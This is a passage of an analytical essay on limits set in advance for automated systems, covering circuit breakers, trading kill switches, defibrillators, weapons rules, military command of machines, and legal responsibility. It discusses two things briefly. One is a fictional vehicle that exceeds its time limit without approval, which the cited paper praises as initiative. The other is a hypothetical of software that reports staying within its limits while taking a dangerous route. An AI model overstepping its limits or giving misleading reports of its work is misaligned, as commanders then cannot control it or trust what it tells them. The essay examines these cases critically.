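The mechanism itself worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Working Group also concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market, because prices jumped around less after the reopening. This evidence is weaker, since three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most unsettled, and some calming would probably have happened anyway. Another reason for caution is that the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

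*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to separate the effect of trading halts from other changes. Prices were more volatile and spreads wider right after trading resumed, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. The paper concludes that the halts were helpful on balance.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

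An investor who may be unable to sell for the next 15 minutes has a reason to sell now. Selling pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a trading halt. With a halt, the price has to fall further to attract buyers willing to risk being stuck with the shares, and volatility rises faster and faster as the price nears the threshold. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that they found the same pattern in trading records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Trading volume also rose, and further falls became more likely. It is difficult to prove from such records that the halt was the cause, because traders would be nervous after a 6 per cent fall even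 without one.

The Working Group found no magnet effect. It noted that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 and turned back before reaching 7, and that on 16 March it turned back at 12.18 per cent, short of the 13 per cent threshold. These two days count against a strong effect. The group also argued that the threshold had no special pull because prices kept falling after the 7 per cent halts, but the worry is about selling before a halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, announced a further study of March 2020. Global Trading reports that traders in the study tended to hold back just before the halts. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in that finding.

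China's experience is the clearest failure. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. Once trading resumed after the first halt, investors were only two percentage points from being locked in overnight. The American thresholds in 1997 were also close together, at about 4.5 and 7.2 per cent, and many people later thought this had added to the selling. The present American thresholds are at least six points apart, which may be why the evidence from 2020 shows much milder effects.

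Chen recommends setting the threshold according to how volatile the market normally is. Suppose an index moves at random through the day, and the standard deviation of its daily moves is 2 per cent. It would fall 8 per cent at some point in the day about once in 60 years. If the standard deviation were 4 per cent, this would happen about 11 times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than this simple model predicts, but the same threshold can clearly interrupt trading far more often in one market than in another.

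Trading halts have become almost routine in South Korea in 2026. The exchange stops trading for 20 minutes after the main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8 per cent for a minute. IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that the halt on 6 November was the tenth or eleventh of the year, depending on the count. Two chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the index, so bad news about one industry can stop the whole market.

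The KOSPI moved very differently after each halt. On 28 July, the exchange halted trading at around 10:14 a.m. (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026), and IBTimes Australia's *South Korea's KOSPI Plunges 10.84% in Historic Crash* reports that the index closed 10.84 per cent down. On 15 October it closed 7.57 per cent down (UA.News, *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%*, 2026), and on 6 November it recovered to a loss of 6.02 per cent. These closing prices don't show what the market would have done without a halt.

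Korea also has a narrower limit called the "sidecar" (Han, 2026, *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall*). If index futures are down more than 5 per cent for a minute, computer-generated sell orders are suspended for five minutes while other trading continues. On 28 July the sidecar took effect about an hour before the full halt and did not prevent it.

Chen would also like regulators to look for direct signs of disorder, such as missing buyers, instead of relying on price alone. A large fall may be a sensible response to bad news, and he saw no obvious signs of malfunction before the 2020 halts. But under the price rule, traders can see exactly how close the index is to the 7 per cent fall that triggers a halt. A rule based on disorder would be harder to define, and traders who couldn't predict a halt might withdraw early.

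### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

Firms also set their own limits, partly because the law requires it and partly because exchange-wide limits do little about a single firm's faulty program. A *pre-trade limit* is a check on each order before it leaves the firm. The check must count every waiting order as if it had already gone through. If a program may hold $10 million of a share, already holds $6 million and has orders waiting to buy $3 million more, the check should block another order to buy $2 million.

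Part of Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 got past the limits set in advance because none covered the whole basket of shares. Anyone setting limits must therefore consider what a program could do with a thousand permitted orders, as well as with one.

A *kill switch* cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A person can press it, or it can act automatically when losses or order rates pass a set level. Knight Capital had no automatic stop and lost about $10 million a minute on average for 45 minutes. A prompt stop would still have left Knight holding any shares the program had already bought. A switch can also hurt other traders, because a market maker that disconnects withdraws its offers to buy, as many did in the 2010 crash.

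The designer of a kill switch must therefore decide what counts as a safe stop. A drone that shuts down in flight will fall, so the designer has to specify whether it should hover, land or return. Outsiders cannot easily measure how well these controls work, because firms publicise failures such as Knight's only when they have to and seldom mention the orders their limits blocked.

### The defibrillator's settings

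An implanted defibrillator treats dangerously fast heart rhythms in people at risk of them. The worst of these rhythms cause unconsciousness within seconds and death within minutes, so the device has to act without human approval. It measures the time between heartbeats, and if the heart rate stays above a programmed level for a programmed length of time, it paces the heart rapidly for a moment to interrupt the rhythm, or gives a shock.

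A fast pulse can also come from exercise or from a less dangerous rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. Treatment is then inappropriate, and a shock is painful and frightening. In the MADIT-RIT trial, Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) tested whether programming the device differently could prevent inappropriate treatment. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three programs and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. None of the patients had previously had the kind of dangerous rhythm the device treats.

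| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a rate of at least (beats a minute) | 170 after 2.5 seconds; 200 after 1 second | 200 after 2.5 seconds | 170 after 60 seconds; 200 after 12 seconds; 250 after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients who had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new programs cut inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. The high-rate program also cut the risk of death by about 55 per cent. The delayed program's reduction of about 44 per cent could be due to chance. Only 71 patients died in total, so the true benefit may be much smaller. The reason for the benefit is also uncertain, though unnecessary treatment may itself harm the heart.

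Waiting helps because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Suppose a harmless type lasts ten seconds on average and is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that it is still going after t seconds is e^(−t/10), which is 78 per cent after 2.5 seconds, 30 per cent after 12 and about a quarter of 1 per cent after 60. A device that waits longer therefore avoids treating most of these episodes, even though it is no better at telling rhythms apart. The same delay could be fatal for a patient who is already unconscious, so the delayed program still acted within 2.5 seconds at the highest heart rates.

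People chose the rate and delay, and the usual choice was wrong. Treating early must have seemed cautious. A single doctor would have had trouble noticing the mistake, because deaths were rare and each patient had only one set of settings. International guidance from 2015 recommended higher rates and longer delays for most such patients. Hospitals and armies that rely on preset limits should probably test them as carefully as the system itself, though few can run a randomised trial with 1,500 cases.

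### Bounds on weapons

Armed forces set limits through rules of engagement, orders that tell units when they may use force and against what. Air-defence units in NATO countries also use three short instructions:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: fire at anything not identified as friendly.

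A crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". By choosing between these orders, the commander decides beforehand whether it is worse to miss an attacker or to hit a bystander. A hospital makes a similar choice when it sets an alert threshold.

An automatic mode needs narrower limits. A ship's captain might allow automatic fire only at objects that are below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship from the north. An airliner at cruising height would be above the height limit, so the system would not fire at it automatically, however the software classified it.

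Limits on time reduce the danger further. Suppose a friendly or civilian object meets all the conditions once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of such an encounter is 1 in 2,000 if the captain switches on the automatic mode for half an hour during an attack, and 51 per cent if the captain leaves it on for a 30-day patrol. Halving the area covered would roughly halve the rate of encounters. None of these limits helps if the sensors are wrong about height or speed, since the software applies the limits to the sensors' measurements.

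### Mission command with a machine as subordinate

Mission command applies a similar idea to people. A commander sets the purpose and limits, and subordinates choose their own method within them. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command, though member states apply it in quite different ways.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a commander give a machine a purpose and limits, and that the machine decide how to act within them. The paper offers this as a replacement for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which it takes to mean that a person oversees the system directly and can intervene. Intervention requires a link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up much of the machine's speed. S. Kate Devitt had introduced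 the term *meaningful human command* in 2023 with the slightly different idea that commanders should write advance directives for weapons, as patients do for their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional story:

1. A driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover.
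2. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, to report if it becomes too easy to detect, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.
3. The track is dustier than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and tells the commander.
4. A fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message about it doesn't get through.
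5. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues count the fictional vehicle's detour as disciplined initiative, the freedom a good subordinate uses to serve the commander's purpose. In 2020 Robert Bunker, writing for an American army association, asked whether seven principles of mission command could apply to machines. He answered yes for competence and accepting risk, no for mutual trust, and gave mixed answers for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues use their story to argue that all four mixed answers should be yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. The story helps explain their proposal but can't serve as a test, because they chose what the vehicle does.

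It also exposes a gap in the order, since the commander never said whether the vehicle should wait for a reply or what it should do without a link. Carrying on was sensible with a dying soldier aboard, but it would be alarming if an armed vehicle crossed a limit on where it may fire because it could not reach its commander. Orders to machines therefore need to separate limits that the machine may relax for the mission, such as journey time, from limits that always hold.

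Critics of the analogy object that a human subordinate understands why the commander wants something and can refuse. An officer who finds families sheltering in a building on the target list can hold fire, even though no rule mentions that building. Software follows its specification, so if its measure of detectability includes dust but not engine noise, it may choose a loud route past an enemy post and report that it stayed within its limits. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026) includes judgement, mutual trust and a clear understanding of orders among the human qualities that mission command relied on until recently.

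Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot trust its commander, but they think the commander's confidence in a tested machine may be enough. They also admit that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure what a machine understands. This is a serious gap because their proposal depends on shared understanding.

The objection idealises people, who misread orders and sometimes obey unlawful ones. It also fits older software better than systems built on language models, which can interpret an order in ordinary words and may decline it. But whether they decline depends on training and wording, and a commander can't yet count on it in untested situations. The analogy seems good enough for moving supplies or casualties, where the aim is easy to state and most mistakes are recoverable. It is much weaker for choosing human targets, because that is when a commander most needs a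 subordinate who will notice what the order left out.

### Where limits fail

The most obvious problem with limits set in advance is that they can miss unforeseen cases. The halts and price bands for American shares apply only in regular trading hours, but news also arrives at night. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, index futures had already fallen overnight to their own limit of 5 per cent. They couldn't trade any lower, so nobody could see how far prices would have gone. On 16 March, shares reached the threshold for a halt one second after the opening. The futures exchange later widened its overnight limit to 7 per cent. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal by the trading firm Optiver, also calls for coordinated rules outside regular hours. In May 2026 the committee in charge of price bands was still preparing a version for overnight trading.

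*Several systems can each stay within their limits and still do harm together.* Suppose 20 programs may each sell up to £50 million of shares a minute, and buyers can absorb £400 million. If all 20 sell at their limit, £1 billion of shares reaches the market each minute and the price collapses, though no firm has broken a rule. Only someone who can see the total, such as the exchange, can tell when to stop.

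Limits can also interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices grew sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt. Pausing one share makes most sense when the rest of the market is trading normally and can serve as a guide to its value. In March 2020, more than 28 per cent of shares on the two main American exchanges were paused at least once, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

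*Pressure to widen limits* builds because tight limits cause visible trouble. If a limit blocks 50 legitimate orders a month and prevents one disaster in ten years, staff see 6,000 legitimate orders blocked for each disaster prevented. Temporary changes, such as Citigroup's loosening of a control during the pandemic, should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide again whether to keep them.

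Some widening is justified, as the history of the first American market-wide threshold shows.

| Approved | First threshold | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow Jones index, then 12% | As the index rose, 250 points shrank to about 4% by January 1997 |
| 1997 | 350 points, then 5.4% | Trading stopped that October after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10% | The 2010 crash reached about 9% without a halt |
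| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020; the Working Group recommended no change |

A limit fixed in points became tighter every year as prices rose, without anyone deciding to tighten it. Exchanges both loosened and tightened such limits, usually after an event had shown that the old number was wrong.

War adds competition to these pressures. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that once AI can do every mental task as well as people, any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. There has been no war between such forces to support this prediction. His argument also applies more to human approval or monitoring of each action than to limits, which add no delay, and he expects the commander's intent to matter a great deal. But limits still rule out some attacks that might succeed, so a losing force will want to relax them. It will have to decide quickly,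 with little chance to test the new limits.

### Room to stretch

In 2018 David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people cope with failures in complex systems, set out a theory of *graceful extensibility*, a system's ability to adapt when events go beyond what it was prepared for. Fixed limits don't provide this ability. The opposite is brittleness, and a brittle system performs well up to its boundary and then suddenly collapses.

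Woods starts from the claim that every person, team or machine has a finite capacity to adapt, and that surprises will eventually exceed it. Better limits change the point at which this happens but can't prevent it. Each unit therefore needs to track how much capacity it has left, and neighbouring units need to be able and willing to provide more before it runs out.

Timing matters a great deal here. Let C be a team's capacity, L its present load, g the rate at which the load is growing, and h the time it takes for help to arrive. The team must call for help while

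(C − L)/g ≥ h.

Suppose fraud analysts can investigate 100 blocked payments an hour. They now receive 70 an hour, and that number is rising by 10 every hour, so they will reach capacity in three hours. If extra staff need two hours to start, the manager has to call them within an hour, before the load passes 80. An alarm set at 100 would sound two hours too late.

As each trading halt approached in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept it open until trading had fully resumed. The call was essential because the futures exchange did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff heard the news on the call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the Working Group attributes partly to practice.

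Woods's theory rests mainly on case studies, and managers can't use it to work out how much spare capacity to pay for. Spare staff look wasteful in a quiet year, so cutting them is easy to justify. Some of the theory's advice costs little to follow, however. The fictional vehicle had used about half of its 5 per cent allowance when it reported the dust to the commander. The radio link still worked, so the two could have agreed then what the vehicle should do if the track was blocked and the radio failed.

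## Who is responsible for a shared decision

People who set limits in advance may never see the action that follows, so it can be hard to say who should answer for it when something goes wrong. An opinion article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's software recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. An allied intelligence team that the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target.

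In the article, the strike goes well. Suppose instead that the missile hits a clinic in a building that was a vehicle workshop until the year before, and that an inquiry finds the following facts.

| Party | Contribution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built a model that scores sites partly from existing records | Warned buyers that old records would make the scores unreliable |
| Data owner | Left "workshop" in the allied database | Had thousands of records to update and ranked this one low |
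| Integrator | Connected the database to the commander's screen without showing the age of each record | The contract did not ask for it |
| Operator | Passed on the recommendation and its score | Could not open the underlying record |
| Commander | Approved the strike | Consulted a lawyer and followed the usual procedure |

Each of the five could have prevented the strike, and each can point to four others who could have too. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. A court can divide compensation among five parties, but it can convict a person of a crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind, and here nobody was more than careless.

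If a confidence score of 0.94 is well calibrated, about 6 in every 100 strike recommendations with that score will be wrong, so a commander who approves 50 of them should expect about three wrong strikes. Each approval may look reasonable by itself, but whoever decided that 0.94 was good enough for a strike probably had more influence on the number of mistakes than any commander who relied on it.

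The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The integrator might need 40 hours, once, to display the age of every record. Looking up the age by hand, at ten minutes a target, would take staff 167 hours for 1,000 targets, and a commander with ninety seconds couldn't do it at all. Calabresi's rule is a good guide to who should pay and who should fix the fault, but not to who deserves blame.

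### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody deserves it. His argument, in *The Responsibility Gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves. An operator who follows the manual is therefore not to blame if the machine does something else.
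3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own behaviour, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. Nobody then meets the condition for responsibility, and blaming anyone would be unjust.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

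Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the result. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but is still at fault for letting it loose. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with learning machines. This seems right about most cases, but it leaves some responsibility unaccounted for, because people usually consider it worse to kill someone than to take a risk that happens to kill.

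Many of the systems in use also don't fit step 3. A hospital's sepsis model, for example, typically keeps the same weights until the next update, so its maker can test each version. In the clinic example, the strike went wrong without any machine needing to learn after delivery. Matthias's argument applies better to trading agents that keep adjusting to each other.

### Blame for the nearest person

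In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish draws on the history of accidents to argue that the operator of an automated system often takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who thought a valve was closed when it had stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

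In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. American investigators criticised the company's safety practices as well as the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The idea needs care, as the Uber case also shows. The driver had less control than her title suggested, but she would probably have had a better chance of stopping the car if she had watched the road. A few well-known accidents also can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Regulators fined the firms after the failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup, so blame doesn't have to fall on the nearest person, at least when the law has already made someone else responsible.

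### Two conditions for meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018 what people would need for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. They proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

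The clinic strike fails on tracking, because the software would have made the same recommendation whether the building was a workshop or a clinic. It probably fails on tracing too, because the developer understood the model but not the target, and the commander accepted responsibility without understanding the model.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An implanted defibrillator can meet both if it responds to the dangerous rhythms that doctors want it to treat and a doctor who understands the device chose its settings. A system with an approval button can still fail to meet either condition.

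One objection to tracking is that people in the same organisation have conflicting reasons. A commander may want speed while the legal officer wants another photograph, and tracking provides no rule for deciding whose reasons should prevail. Tracking is also hard to measure. A tester could show the software 100 pairs of sites that differ in one respect, such as a new sign for a clinic, and count how often the recommendation changes. But this would only cover differences the tester had thought of.

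A more practical weakness of tracing is that an organisation can send an officer on a short course, have the officer sign a form, and present the signature as proof of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept that, since they require real understanding, but an inspector can check a signature much more easily than understanding. An organisation that applies tracing badly could therefore be choosing in advance who will take the blame.

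### The American rules for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. Its definitions depend on who selects the target, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

| Class | Who selects the target | Is a special senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator chooses a particular target or group | No |
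| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Not for certain defensive uses against objects, such as protecting a crewed ship; otherwise generally yes |
| Autonomous | The weapon, without further input | Yes, with an exception for some non-lethal uses against objects |

Operator-supervised weapons are formally classed as autonomous weapons. When a review is needed, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. They check, for example, that it will stop or request instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these requirements when there is an urgent military need.

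Pentagon policy requires all autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't have to approve every target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is a reasonable defence, since a ship's crew with twenty seconds to stop a missile can't use the same procedure as a staff with a week to plan a strike.

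But the phrase gives little help to the commander who has ninety seconds to decide. Britain and NATO use similar wording, and The Cove criticises Australia for not yet publishing an operational standard of its own. The law of war still applies to everyone, so commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The article suggests that the legal officer help them by asking five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. An officer with thirty seconds would have six for each question. The questions would be more useful if staff had to answer most of them before the countdown began.

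The line between the classes is also not always clear. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a target that a person has selected, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could have gone 10 kilometres, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres and decide which tanks belonged to the group. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation would be responsible.

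Under these definitions, a missile fired at a building that a commander has selected is at most semi-autonomous, so the special review does not apply, however much software influenced the choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The tools used before the Minab strike would then have received far more scrutiny, though reviewers would also have had to examine the database behind them.

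### A rewrite that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. No update seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide to American policy.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But a developer that can't restrict its product after delivery has less responsibility for how the military uses it, and the government has more. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability mostly concerns speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not specify who is accountable for a mistaken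 strike.

This division of responsibility was already in dispute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that prohibited using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 goes into more detail than the directive. It would require:

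- ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could help trace responsibility. In the clinic example, investigators might learn from them that the entry's age was available but never appeared on the commander's screen. Near misses would help too, because disasters are too rare to reveal most faults. However, the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

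The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang said the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress in the summer.

Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries NPR reporting, four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

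Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across 300, and some of the ten were still at an early stage. More worryingly, the division that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February, or roughly one person for every 100 projects. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment, so the staff shortage may partly reflect a choice of priorities.

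Hegseth also plans to create a single Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for first operations. According to the National Law Review, the president can create a command without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation.

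A single command could make responsibility clearer, because the same officer would oversee much of the chain from manufacturer to trained unit. But it could also make testing less independent. The Senate's draft would give a similar command authority over operational testing, so a commander under pressure to deliver weapons quickly might also decide whether they had passed.

### The talks in Geneva

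International rules are no closer to assigning responsibility. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group can recommend a binding protocol, and that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement".

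Activists cited in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Those states could try to agree a treaty outside the convention, but the countries that build most of these weapons might not join.

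### Doctors and the software they use

In medicine, a harmed patient usually has to show negligence, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that American doctors who follow ordinary practice are fairly safe from liability, even if an AI recommended something unusual that would have worked better. Doctors are much more exposed if they follow an unusual recommendation that turns out to be wrong. The law therefore encourages them to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

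This may change as AI becomes ordinary practice. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A nurse who receives about 30 sepsis alerts for each useful one could face the same problem. After a death, the hospital's records will contain the correct alert, timestamped, and a jury may find it hard to imagine the 29 alerts that weren't useful.

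Patients can also sue the hospital or the manufacturer. American makers of drugs and devices can often argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for protecting the patient. Software makers may try the same defence. In the European Union, new product-liability rules explicitly treat software as a product. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and don't require the injured person to prove that the maker was negligent.

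Responsibility is simpler to divide when no clinician reads the result. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for it, and the maker of LumineticsCore, the eye-disease test, carries malpractice insurance. Responsibility then lies with the developer, which had the most control over the diagnosis, rather than with a clinic assistant who only took the photographs.

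American device law draws its own line between software that decides and software that advises. Under a 2016 statute, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
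4. The professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Everything else that diagnoses or treats is generally a device, though the FDA does not actively regulate all of it. FDA guidance from 2022 classified software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis or stroke alarms, as a device because a hurried clinician can't properly review the reasons behind its output. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some software that gives only one recommendation, but the four conditions in the statute did not change.

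The fourth condition fits what happens when clinicians have less time to decide, but it depends on what they *could* check. A program that lists its reasons can qualify even if most doctors click past them. In that case, patients lose the regulator's review and benefit little from the doctor's.

### Trading rules that put the duty on the firm

Financial regulators rely much less on a person reviewing each decision. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit limits or that look mistaken in price or size. Brokers must run these checks before an order reaches the exchange and must generally keep direct and exclusive control over them. The chief executive must certify every year that the firm's checks comply with the rule.

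European rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require a firm to test its trading programs. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each program's use and any substantial update. During trading, the firm must have limits on orders, a way to cancel them all, and staff who monitor the activity and receive alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must also review its systems every year. These rules do not require a person to approve individual trades.

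These rules largely avoid the problem of many hands. The SEC did not need to decide whether the technician, programmers or managers were most to blame for Knight's failure, because the firm had a duty to have working controls. The firm was also best placed to find the cheapest fix. Individuals can still be liable for their own misconduct.

A fine may be too small to change how a very profitable firm behaves, however, and twenty firms can each obey the rules while their programs all sell at the same time. Holding a firm responsible also requires a regulator with power over it. International law similarly makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or contractor made the mistake. But courts often cannot hear a claim against a state without its consent, so the families of people killed in a mistaken strike may have no body like the SEC that can hold the state responsible.

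### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act combines duties on firms with duties about human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
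- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for some biometric identification. For most other systems, a person who monitors the software and can stop it may be enough.

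The Act applies very unevenly across the three domains. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

| Use | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Purely military targeting | No, the Act excludes it | None |
| Medical-device software that needs an outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
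| Ranking emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting payment fraud | No, the Act exempts it from the credit category | None |
| Trading shares | No, it is not on the list | None |

The oversight duties therefore cover credit decisions, which often allow time for review, but not share trades, which don't. The military exclusion rests instead on the member states' continuing responsibility for national security.

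European data-protection law limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. In 2023, the EU's top court ruled that a German credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score does not make the decision a human one. The same reasoning would cast doubt on any army's claim that a few seconds of approval count as human judgement.

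### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

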